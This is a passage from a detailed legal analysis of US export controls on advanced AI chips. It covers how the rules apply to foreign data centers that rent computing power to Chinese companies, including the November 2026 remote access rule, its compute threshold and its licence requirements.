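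Critics say that BIS created a gap and then pretended it had never existed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, argued that BIS had stopped enforcing certain regulations without clearly stating which ones, and that this may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips "all legally and without a license". A Chinese commentator writing as Ling Gen described the guidance as "less about discovering a loophole and more about admitting one was created". On 2 June, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies through outdated rules.

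The official view is stronger on the law, because the licence requirement was in the regulations throughout and a press release could not repeal it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications needed to put even its policy of not enforcing the requirement into effect. But the critics are probably right about what happened in practice. A server maker or distributor without a letter like Nvidia's could reasonably have read the announcement as permission, and BIS took a year to correct that reading.

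McGuire also complained that the guidance did not address a separate problem. According to McGuire, BIS no longer required foundries such as TSMC to carry out extra checks on orders for AI chips, so a Chinese company might have its own designs made in Taiwan through a shell company.

### What the guidance left unclear

The guidance may have made the headquarters test stricter than it was in 2023. The original version applied only if the supplier had "knowledge" of the Chinese parent. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that the requirement in section 742.6 has no such condition. BIS could therefore pursue a supplier that had asked sensible questions and received false answers. Baker McKenzie instead describes the non-enforcement policy as effectively a return to the 2023 test, which would restore the knowledge condition. Hogan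 Lovells' reading seems better, since BIS expressly cited section 742.6.

The meaning of "ultimate parent company" is also unclear. If a Chinese company and an Emirati company each own half of an operator in Singapore, the operator might have two ultimate parents, one or none. Baker McKenzie notes that lawyers have been asking about this since 2023, and that BIS added to the confusion by using the plural "ultimate parent companies" at one point in the guidance. Ownership can be hard to trace even when the test is clear. Another Chinese commentator predicted that companies would respond by using more intermediaries, and observed that foreign governments have no duty to help the United States trace ownership through them.

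General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from using, storing, servicing or selling an item if they know that someone broke the EAR in supplying it. A data center company that bought servers during the gap could therefore have been barred from switching them on. BIS said that "bona fide operators" who already had the chips and otherwise followed the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing them, "until further notice", but it did not define a bona fide operator. It offered no similar relief to the companies that had sold the chips, and referred readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

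BIS restated the headquarters requirement in the remote access rule, so the argument about 2025 now matters mainly for chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already bought.

### A server's journey from Taiwan to Johor

A manufacturer in Taiwan builds a server with chips covered by paragraph "a" of entry 3A090 and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. A month later, the distributor sells it to an operator in Johor. Two years after that, the operator sells it to the firm next door.

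| Step | Legal event | Responsible party | Licence under the two tests before 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan to Singapore | Reexport | Taiwanese manufacturer | Only if the distributor has a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent |
| Singapore to Johor | Reexport | Singaporean distributor | Only if the operator does |
| Johor operator to its neighbor | In-country transfer | Johor operator | Only if the neighbor does |

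None of the steps in the table is an export, because the server has never been in the United States. None of the companies is American. The foreign direct product rule makes the server subject to the EAR at the start, and each company after that is responsible for its own step.

Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the manufacturer had already known that the server was meant for Johor, the first shipment would have been a reexport to Malaysia, and the manufacturer would have had to find out about the operator as well as the distributor. If the distributor had sent the server to Dubai instead, it would have needed a licence no matter who owned the buyer.

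A foreign operator is most likely to overlook the last step. The sale is between two Malaysian companies, under Malaysian law, and the server may move only a few meters or stay in the same rack. But if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Shanghai company, the operator needs a US licence, which BIS would probably refuse. On Hogan Lovells' reading, not knowing about the Shanghai parent would not excuse the operator.

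Since 19 November 2026, all three steps have generally required a licence, even if no Chinese company is involved, because the remote access rule added Singapore and Malaysia to the destination test. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are excluded, subject to reporting.

The operator might also keep the server and rent its computing power to the Shanghai company. The operator would still possess and run the machine, so it is much less obvious that the end user has changed. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

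## Did renting out a chip count as a transfer before November 2026?

As far as anyone can tell, renting out a chip usually did not count as a transfer before the remote access rule. An operator that kept its servers and rented their computing power to a Chinese company generally did not need a US licence, and companies, their lawyers and BIS mostly acted on that understanding. But the EAR did not fully settle the question. The argument that renting was not a transfer was weaker where one tenant took over a whole cluster for years, and BIS has since described the old law in terms that could cast doubt on some past rentals.

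### Where the chip is and who uses it

Controls on hardware work best when the user has to be near the machine. A factory in Shanghai cannot do much with a milling machine in Johor unless it imports the finished parts, so a government that controls where the machine goes largely controls who benefits from it. This does not hold for AI chips, because a company in Shanghai can train a model on servers in Johor almost as easily as on its own and then download the model.

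The United States could in principle control the model file instead. The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS never enforced that rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the remote access rule removes the entry.

If neither the server nor the file is a problem, the only remaining way to regulate a rental is to treat it as an in-country transfer, on the ground that the end use or end user has changed. Whether the end user has changed depends on who counts as the end user of a rented server. Part 772 of the EAR defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. This person can be the purchaser, but not a forwarding agent or intermediary.

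This definition works well for a sale, where the same company normally receives and uses the server. In a rental, the operator receives the server and the tenant arguably uses it, so neither fits the definition perfectly.

Under what could be called the possession reading, the operator is the end user because it received the server and uses it to run a rental business. The tenant receives only the results of its computations. The end user therefore stays the same no matter who logs in, so there is no transfer. This would be true even if the tenant were on the Entity List, because a listed company has not received an item unless it becomes the end user or another party to the supply of the hardware.

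On the control reading, a tenant with a whole cluster to itself has effectively received the hardware, because it decides what the chips do, nobody else can use them, and it gets nearly all of the benefit. The operator looks more like the intermediary that the definition excludes. Renting out the cluster would then change the end user, and the headquarters test would require a licence if the tenant were Chinese.

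Renting out a chip might also count as a transfer because the chip's end use changes, even if the operator remains the end user. If an operator's servers go from hosting online shops to training a model for a company in Shanghai, it is easier to call this a change in end use than a change in end user. However, a transfer needs a licence only if another part of the EAR requires one. Before November 2026, the EAR had no general end-use control on computing for Chinese companies, and the headquarters test depended on who received the chips. For a Malaysian operator, a change in end use therefore mattered only if the EAR already restricted the new use, as it did for work on weapons of mass destruction.

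### Evidence that renting was not a transfer

BIS addressed cloud computing long before the chip controls, in the 2009 and 2014 opinions that put computing capacity outside the EAR. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also said in several opinions that a company did not export software by hosting it on a US server and letting foreigners use it remotely. This applied only if the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

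These opinions are good evidence that an hour of computing time is not an "item", but weaker evidence about whether selling that time transfers the server. An in-country transfer can happen only within a foreign country, so a provider with servers in the United States, unlike an operator in Johor, had no reason to ask whether a new customer changed the servers' end user. Still, it would have been strange for BIS to tell the industry that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR if it thought the same sale could transfer the hardware.

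The condition about software also matters to foreign operators, because the opinions protect remote use but not everything an operator might provide with it. If a Johor operator rents servers to a Shanghai company and also sends the company a controlled program to install on its own computers, the operator has supplied an item to China, even though the chips have not moved.

BIS's later conduct also fits the possession reading. In January 2026, it set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. According to the Federal Register, one condition required the buyer to screen its customers to prevent "unauthorized remote access to unauthorized parties", such as parties restricted under part 744 of the EAR. BIS could impose this condition because a buyer in China already needed a licence. An independent Malaysian operator did not need one, so BIS had no licence to attach such a condition to.

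In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies were getting access to Nvidia hardware abroad. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the staff were compiling two lists of countries. One covered countries with black markets that physically moved restricted chips into China, and the other covered countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The Next Web calls the second list unusual for an enforcement office because remote access was not illegal.

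The review is decent evidence that the enforcement staff did not consider these rentals unlicensed transfers. If they had, they could have opened cases against the operators, some of whom the press had already named. The known investigation of Megaspeed concerns possible diversion of hardware to China, not the rental of computing power to Alibaba. But investigators often gather facts before they settle on a legal theory, so the review does not show that BIS had ruled out treating the rentals as transfers.

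Others in Washington also treated rentals as a gap in the law. Commerce drafted rules on rentals but shelved them, and the House passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. Nvidia had no objection to ByteDance's planned rental from Aolani. None of this binds BIS, but the attempts to close the gap suggest that existing law did not cover rentals.

The control reading is also awkward in the Gulf, where the destination test applied to buyers of any nationality. If every new tenant were a new end user, an operator in Dubai could have needed a new US licence, or permission under its existing one, to rent a few chips to a French university for an afternoon. BIS probably did not intend this. Counting only exclusive, long-term rentals as transfers would mostly avoid the problem, but the definition does not specify how long or how exclusive a rental would have to be.

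### The policy statement of May 2025

The best evidence for the control reading is a two-page policy statement that BIS (2025) issued on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS presented the statement as "an update to previous advisory opinions" and listed three activities that might require a licence:

- Supplying advanced chips to a company such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of parties headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau.
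- Making an in-country transfer of chips "already in the possession of" such a provider, knowing that "the transferee" will use them for the same purpose.
- Providing support or performing a contract, as a US person, knowing that this may assist such training.

BIS appears to have written the item on in-country transfers with rentals in mind. The item covers chips already in the data center, and BIS notes that a change in end use or end user can be a transfer. Crowell & Moring, in its summary of the statement, adds that this scenario applies to non-US persons as well as Americans. BIS seems to have been worried about cases like a Malaysian operator letting a Chinese company take over its cluster.

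BIS said that a transfer might need a licence, which leaves open whether a rental is a transfer. Its statement would still make sense if it covered only transfers such as an operator selling chips in its possession to another local company. The word "transferee" also suggests that somebody receives the chips.

The wording on new shipments counts against the control reading. In it, the cloud provider itself "will use these items to conduct training" for the Chinese customer, which makes the operator the user and the Chinese company its client, much as on the possession reading. BIS may not have chosen its words this carefully, but in that case its use of "transferee" is weak evidence too.

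Whichever reading is right, the statement applied only when there was knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The EAR's military-intelligence control, in section 744.22, targets the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of armed forces and work that supports them. A Chinese company training a consumer chatbot would not normally meet this condition, even if the chatbot might later be useful to the army.

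This limit is easy to miss because BIS put it in the sentence before the list, and each item in the list mentions only training for parties headquartered in the restricted countries. A compliance officer who read only the list could have concluded that all training for Chinese companies needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's overview of the statement describes the condition as knowledge that the model will be used for Chinese or other embargoed-country companies, but its detailed account gives the correct, narrower condition.

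The statement also covered only training, which BIS defined as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to improve its performance. It did not cover running a finished model for users. It also did not cover renting out the weaker chips in paragraph "b" of entry 3A090, at least on their own, because BIS listed only the chips in paragraph "a" and the related computers and servers.

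Finally, the policy statement was guidance and did not amend the EAR. In it, BIS wrote that the activities "may" trigger existing requirements. The statement could not make a rental a transfer if the regulations did not already treat it as one.

Foreign operators still had reason to take the statement seriously. Hughes Hubbard (2025), a law firm, read it as a warning to data centers that Chinese clients might use, and expected BIS to rely on the "high probability" part of the knowledge definition in future enforcement. BIS had written that access to these chips for training "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses. An operator who avoided asking questions might face enforcement if BIS could show that such a use was highly probable in a particular case, and not just possible, for example because the tenant had contracts with a military intelligence unit. BIS could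 not plausibly show this for every Chinese company.

In separate guidance issued the same day, BIS told sellers to obtain certificates from their customers about end users and end uses. Customers were to promise not to transfer the chips for restricted military-intelligence or weapons purposes, which BIS said would include certain AI training by cloud providers. An operator that signed a certificate and then broke that promise could have a problem with its supplier, and perhaps with BIS for making a false statement, even if the rental itself was not a transfer.

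BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, because they could provide access to many chips for training. Ten megawatts can power very roughly 5,000 Blackwell chips. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would need about half that, so a data center with capacity for little more than that cluster would have been below the 10-megawatt threshold.

The item on US persons covers what an American does, so it can apply whether or not renting out a chip counts as a transfer. If a US citizen works as an engineer for a Malaysian operator and knowingly helps a Chinese tenant train a model for military intelligence, that engineer may need a licence, whoever the end user of the server is. The item does not cover the operator's Malaysian engineers.

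BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" military-intelligence or weapons uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". "Could support" is a much lower standard than knowing that a model will be used that way. Crowell & Moring compares the threat to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for business that US law does not directly forbid. BIS could therefore act against an operator without deciding whether renting was a transfer.

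### Three rentals under the old law

Suppose in each case that an independent operator in Johor has lawfully bought servers with chips covered by paragraph "a" of entry 3A090. Its customer is a company in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List, and the operator has no reason to suspect a weapons or military-intelligence use. The date is before 19 November 2026.

**Shared hourly rental.** The Shanghai company rents 64 chips for six hours. The operator's software assigns the job to whichever chips are free, and a Malaysian bank uses the same chips that evening. The operator almost certainly did not need a licence. The tenant could not identify the chips it had used, so it could hardly be said to have received them. If this were a transfer, each chip would have several end users a day, and the operator would have to apply for a licence before it knew which chips to list.

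The result would be the same if the company rented by the hour every day for a year, even though it might use as much computing power as a tenant with its own small cluster. On either reading, the old law regulated hardware, not the amount of computation, which is one reason it was a poor tool for limiting what Chinese developers could train.

**A five-year exclusive lease.** The operator leases 32 systems, about 2,300 chips, to the Shanghai company for five years. Nobody else can use them. The company has administrator rights and installs its own software, while the operator supplies electricity and replaces broken parts. By the end of the lease, the chips will be old and worth much less.

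This is the hardest case. The tenant has most of what an owner would want from the cluster, and it is a stretch to say that the operator "ultimately uses" chips it cannot run a program on. But the tenant has not received any hardware. It cannot move, sell or look inside a server, and the operator can cut off its access by switching off the power. The definition requires the end user to receive the item as well as use it, so the possession reading seems somewhat better even here. The 2009 and 2014 opinions also help the operator, since a long lease of capacity is still a way of providing capacity. A cautious operator might reasonably have asked BIS for an opinion before signing.

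The timing of the lease would affect who might be liable. If the operator had already been running the cluster for other customers, the question would be whether the lease was an in-country transfer by the operator. But operators often find the tenant first. Indosat bought its servers after securing INF Tech as a customer, and Megaspeed seems to have ordered machines specifically for Alibaba. On the control reading, the Chinese company in such cases would have been the end user from the start, so the unlicensed step would be the original shipment, not the lease. A supplier that knew about the lease could then be responsible, even though it sold the servers to an independent company in Malaysia or Indonesia.

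Whether a tenant with physical access has received the chips depends largely on what that access involves. If engineers from Shanghai bring hard drives to the data center, load their data under supervision and leave with a finished model, they have not received the servers. Carrying data by hand instead of sending it over the internet does not change a chip's end user. The reported trip to Malaysia in March 2025 may have been a visit of this kind.

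Suppose instead that the operator puts the servers in a locked cage and gives the only keys to the Shanghai company, whose staff can open the machines, swap parts and take servers out. The operator now resembles a landlord in a co-location hall. The Shanghai company has received the servers and uses them, so it is the end user on either reading. Even though the operator still owns the servers, it has made an in-country transfer to a China-headquartered company and needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

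Real arrangements can fall between these two. A tenant might have keys but need permission to remove anything, or it might never enter the building but be able to order the operator's staff to do whatever it wants. The definitions set no threshold for how much physical control is enough. Possession can also change later. If Apex, the company linked to Alibaba, seized the equipment that Megaspeed's subsidiary pledged to it, Apex would clearly receive hardware, even if the rental had been lawful until then.

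### BIS's account of the old law

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's remote access rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS could have avoided making these assertions by describing the rule simply as closing a gap.

In the introduction to the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and states that a licence is "at present" required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. Whether that requirement covered chips that were rented out could depend on the word "for". If an operator buys a server for itself and later rents it out, the supplier has not shipped it to a Chinese company. But if the operator orders the server to fill a contract with ByteDance, the supplier has arguably shipped it for ByteDance. If "for"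 is read that broadly, some suppliers and operators already needed a licence before the new control.

Under the new rule, an operator that starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after its servers arrive may need a licence, and BIS calls whoever does this the "party making the transfer". BIS could argue that starting such a service was also a transfer before the new rule, because the basic definition of a transfer already covered changes in end use. The operator's best answer is that, under the old rules, a transfer required a licence only if there was a separate reason to require one, and a change in end use to ordinary commercial computing for a Chinese company was not such a reason.

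Other parts of the same document fit badly with the broad reading. BIS calls the restrictions "new". It gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence to continue, and threatens them with "future export restrictions" rather than penalties for past conduct. In its press release, BIS said the rule was "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of technology. There would be less to align if existing controls already covered most rentals. The word "for" may just be loose drafting, especially as other departments wrote the rule.

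If a past rental was an unlicensed transfer, the operator could face penalties even if it ended the rental on 18 November 2026. General Prohibition Ten also bans dealing in unlawfully supplied items, and Hughes Hubbard points out that this covers financing as well as use. The operator might therefore have to stop using the servers for its Malaysian customers as well, a manufacturer might have to refuse repairs, and a bank might hesitate to refinance the loan. The relief that BIS offered to "bona fide operators" in May 2026 might not help, since it was for companies that otherwise followed the EAR.

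Operators also have to decide whether to apply for a licence under the 90-day provision. An application would presumably tell BIS who the Chinese tenants are and how much computing power they use. This should not worry an operator confident that its past rentals were lawful, but one that takes BIS's broader language seriously might prefer to end the contracts quietly, or first get legal advice about disclosing them.

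BIS would probably struggle to penalize an ordinary past rental. US courts generally expect an agency to give fair warning of what it forbids, and an operator could point to the two advisory opinions, the narrow scope of the 2025 statement and an enforcement review that treated remote use separately from smuggling. BIS would have a stronger case against an operator that gave a Chinese tenant physical control of the servers, or one that knew the tenant was working for military intelligence. Its case against an exclusive lease would be somewhere in between, and a supplier's emails describing the Chinese tenant as the real customer would weaken the defence.

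## What does the November 2026 rule require of a foreign data center?

Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has required a company to get a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. An operator also needs a licence to take on such tenants after its chips have arrived. The rule largely avoids the question of whether renting out a chip counted as a transfer before it took effect. Most shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also now need a licence, even if the data center has no Chinese tenants.

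BIS has had only a few weeks to apply the rule. No court seems to have interpreted it yet, and law firms describe some of its terms differently.

### The conditions in section 744.24

The main control is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. As Morrison Foerster describes it, a company needs a licence when all of these are true:

- The item is one of the advanced computing items, or related software or technology.
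- The company exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
- The company has "knowledge", at that time, of the use described in the next two points.
- The item will be used in a data center that provides access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- The companies getting this access, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in a D:5 country (such as China) or in Macau.

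The control covers the weaker chips in paragraph "b" of entry 3A090 as well as the strongest ones, so it is broader than BIS's policy statement of May 2025. The control excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in the same entry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) points out that BIS defines the products by classification and does not name a chipmaker. An operator therefore cannot avoid the control by switching from Nvidia to another supplier whose chips are in the same entries.

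The exemption for small amounts of US content does not help either. Suppose a European manufacturer builds a $1 million machine that contains $150,000 of covered US chips. The US share is 15%, below the usual 25% limit, but the manufacturer cannot use the exemption if it knows that the machine is going to a data center that section 744.24 covers. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the control applies to the chips regardless of what is built around them. The firm adds that the exemption is unavailable when there is knowledge "at any point in the supply chain", so a distributor could lose it because of something only its supplier knew.

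The licence requirement itself depends on what the company making the shipment or transfer knows when it acts. A manufacturer that sends servers to Johor for a Malaysian bank, with no reason to expect another user, has not broken section 744.24 if a Chinese company rents them two years later. But a manufacturer that has seen its customer's draft lease with ByteDance would need a licence before shipping.

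BIS refers to "direct or indirect access", so the control also covers an operator that rents to a reseller, which then rents to a Chinese company. Tencent's reported deal with Datasection, which went through a third party, had this structure. BIS also refers to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so the control probably covers an operator that runs a training job for the company without giving it a login.

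In its summary of the rule, BIS says that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. These checks are wider than the test for a licence. A Shanghai investor with a 20% stake would not normally make a Singaporean tenant a China-headquartered company, but the operator is apparently still supposed to find out about the investor.

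### How a new tenant becomes a transfer

BIS made the tenant's identity part of the chip's end use, though it could instead have declared that renting out a chip over the internet is an export. Running a server for a Malaysian bank is therefore a different end use from running it in a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A change from the first to the second could already count as an in-country transfer, but the EAR did not require a licence for it, as section 744.24 now does.

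An operator in Johor that signs a large Chinese tenant therefore transfers its servers in the legal sense, even though they stay in the same racks and the operator still owns and runs them. BIS puts the duty to obtain a licence on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or not the party that has the chips took part in the original sale, so a company that bought the servers second-hand has the same duty as the first owner.

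This approach lets BIS leave its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing formally in place, so an hour of computing time is still not an item. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not, on its face, entirely upend the older position but "materially narrows" it. BIS also no longer has to show that the tenant has become the server's end user, which was the weakest part of the argument for treating rentals as transfers.

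The licence requirement still depends on the hardware. Section 744.24 does not apply to a data center that has no items subject to the EAR, no matter how much computing power its Chinese tenants use. Whether Congress gave BIS the power to define an end use this way is also open to challenge.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16) and a threshold of roughly 760 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The B200 can do about 2,250 trillion, which gives a TPP of 36,000 and a threshold of just over 333 chips.

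| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip GB200 system | 40,000 | 301 (five systems) |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip GB300 system | 60,000 | 201 (three systems) |

Nvidia's datasheets also give speeds up to twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. TPP excludes these higher speeds, so an operator that used them would overestimate its total. The GB300's TPP figure is high because the EAR use the bit length that gives the highest TPP, which for that chip is 4 bits. Four-bit calculation is useful for running models but less so for training them. On 16-bit numbers, the GB300 is about as fast as the GB200.

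Three GB300 systems would cost around $11 million at the prices in the orders that Megaspeed's subsidiary placed in 2025. This is a small cluster by industry standards. Every Chinese rental with a published chip count is far above the threshold. The two smallest, INF Tech's in Jakarta and ByteDance's in Norway, are each about seven times as large, and ByteDance's planned rental from Aolani would be over 100 times as large.

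A tenant with 759 H100s, just below the threshold, could train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. However, 759 H100s would not realistically be enough to train a leading model of 2026.

### What counts toward the threshold?

TPP measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how long they are used. On its face, the rule puts a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for one afternoon above the threshold, but not one that rents 700 for five years. This seems backwards if the aim is to limit training, although a supplier would find a threshold based on chip-hours harder to apply before shipping.

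It is less clear whether an operator has to add its Chinese tenants together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.6 million. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies", while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity". BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its introduction to the rule. The plural reading fits the rule's stated purpose somewhat better, which is to restrict data centers that supply significant volumes of computing power to "companies" from these countries. A cautious operator would add the tenants together.

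The word "access" raises a similar problem. A customer of a large cloud might normally use 50 chips but be able to call up 1,000 at any time. If access means the number of chips the customer can use, the operator is already over the threshold. A contractual or technical limit on the number of chips each Chinese tenant can use would avoid the problem.

The control applies to the total across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading a tenant over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites whose networks let them pool their hardware, spread jobs among themselves and keep copies of each other's data, so that they work "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so two sites in different countries can count as one. An ordinary internet connection presumably does not make sites linked, since almost every data center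 has one.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of public comments, so BIS may change or clarify both.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. It says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

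The exemption depends on the type of computing rather than the type of company. ByteDance could have an operator in Malaysia run TikTok's video recommendations without a licence under section 744.24, but it could not use the same amount of computing power to train a chatbot. The two jobs can run on the same chips, and ByteDance could switch between them in minutes. An operator that gives a tenant full control of a cluster may have no way to tell which job is running.

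An operator could ask ByteDance to promise in the contract that it will run only recommender systems. The promise would be useful evidence that the operator did not know of any other use. It would be weaker evidence if the operator could tell from ByteDance's choice of hardware or its support requests that ByteDance was training large language models, because knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.

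It is also unclear how the threshold applies to mixed use. Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 1,000 H100s and uses 600 for recommendations, which are exempt, and 400 for training. The operator needs a licence if the exempt chips count toward the threshold, but not if only the 400 training chips do, since 400 is well below it. Excluding the exempt chips seems more sensible, because counting them could require a licence for a small amount of training that would not need one on its own.

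### How will BIS decide on applications?

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. It is stricter about sales of the strongest chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for which it has kept a presumption of denial. A Chinese company could therefore, in theory, get permission to rent a cluster that it would not get permission to buy.

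BIS may ask for customer screening similar to what it requires for sales to China. It introduced that condition in January 2026, when it moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the screening is aimed particularly at parties on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. The January policy covers different transactions and does not require BIS to impose a similar condition on an operator in Malaysia.

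An operator would need to know a lot about its tenant to make a persuasive application. If the tenant is a reseller, the operator would presumably need to know about the reseller's customers too. Some Chinese companies may prefer to move elsewhere rather than let an operator give this information to the US government.

### Data centers that already had Chinese tenants

Under section 744.24(b)(3), data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Operators whose Chinese tenants run only recommender systems presumably do not need to apply, since BIS mentions that exemption directly after the 90-day requirement.

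Operators have to obtain the licence in that time, which suggests that a pending application is not enough. Under section 750.4 of the EAR, the government has up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, and some kinds of delay do not count toward the 90 days. An operator that applied in early December could still be waiting in mid-February even if BIS had met every deadline.

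BIS says data centers that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The wording is odd because a company that acts without a required licence has normally violated the EAR and may have to pay a penalty, but BIS does not mention penalties here.

The most likely explanation is that BIS has weaker legal authority over chips that an operator has already installed and rented out. Suppose an operator in Johor has rented 1,000 H100s to the same Shanghai company since 2025, and the servers' location, end user and end use do not change on 19 November 2026. There is no export, reexport or transfer for a licence to authorize, so it is hard to see what violation the operator would commit by continuing the rental. BIS can still restrict what the operator buys next, and "future export restrictions" describes that power fairly accurately.

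BIS might not accept this. It claims that companies already needed a licence to supply chips "for" Chinese companies. If so, some of these rentals were never lawful, and the 90-day clause is closer to an amnesty. BIS could also argue that the chips' end use became restricted when the rule took effect. That argument is weaker, because a transfer requires a change in end use, and only the law has changed here. Under either argument, BIS could simply treat the operator as a violator, so it is unclear why it would threaten such an unusual sanction.

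Few rentals will stay unchanged for long. If the Shanghai company leases another 500 chips from the operator, BIS could more plausibly call that a transfer. Even a replacement for a broken chip is a new shipment, and a supplier who knows about the tenant would need a licence to send it. The same applies to covered software or licence keys. The operator might manage without these for some months, but probably not for the rest of a five-year lease.

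Chips that a Malaysian operator bought before the direct product rule became worldwide may have been outside the EAR at the time. BIS would probably argue that a chip's status under the EAR should be judged when the operator transfers it, not when the operator bought it. This seems to be the better reading, since the EAR regulate each shipment or transfer separately, but an operator could contest it.

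Suppliers got much less time than operators. Morrison Foerster describes a separate clause that gives shipments already on their way 30 days, until about 19 December 2026, if they meet certain conditions.

### Shipments to five countries

Under the second part of the rule, a company needs a licence to send even one covered chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer one within any of those countries. This requirement has no computing threshold and applies regardless of who the tenants are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips could end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

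BIS added these countries to the existing destination test, so operators in the Gulf still need licences and most of their competitors in Southeast Asia now need them too.

Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need a licence under this part, as long as someone files the necessary reports. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor files them, while Stan says the US-headquartered companies have to file monthly. Morrison Foerster is probably right, because the party making the shipment is also the one that has to obtain a licence. A US cloud company that ships servers to its own data center in Johor would report on either account.

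The exemption for US companies applies only to the requirement for the five countries. Neither BIS nor the law firms describe a similar exemption in Section 744.24, so a US cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to ByteDance. This could affect a lot of computing power, because US cloud companies hold most of the world's advanced chips.

The two requirements combine as follows for a new shipment:

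| Recipient and location | No large Chinese tenant expected | Large Chinese tenant expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | No licence, but reports | Licence |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Emirati operator in Dubai | Licence | Licence |
| British operator in Norway | No licence | Licence |

A US company therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian competitor. It can equip a data center for local customers without waiting for BIS approval, while the Malaysian operator has to apply for it even if it serves only Malaysian banks.

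BIS will receive licence applications for most new chips going to Malaysia and the Gulf regardless of section 744.24. The section matters more in countries such as Norway, Japan and Australia, where a supplier would otherwise need no licence to sell to an independent operator. It could apply to expansions of rentals like ByteDance's in Norway and Tencent's in Japan, which the five-country requirement would not cover.

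### Foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also affects companies that design their own AI chips. A foundry or packaging company that handles certain advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved or authorized must presume that the chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule narrows the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. An operator in Singapore that planned to have a custom chip made in Taiwan could find this harder than before, even if it had no Chinese tenants.

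BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips and several licence exceptions. It kept one exception, for advanced computing manufacturing, as well as the worldwide scope of the direct product rule. Without that scope, many chips in data centers outside the listed countries might not be subject to the EAR, and section 744.24 would cover much less.

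### A small tenant in Johor

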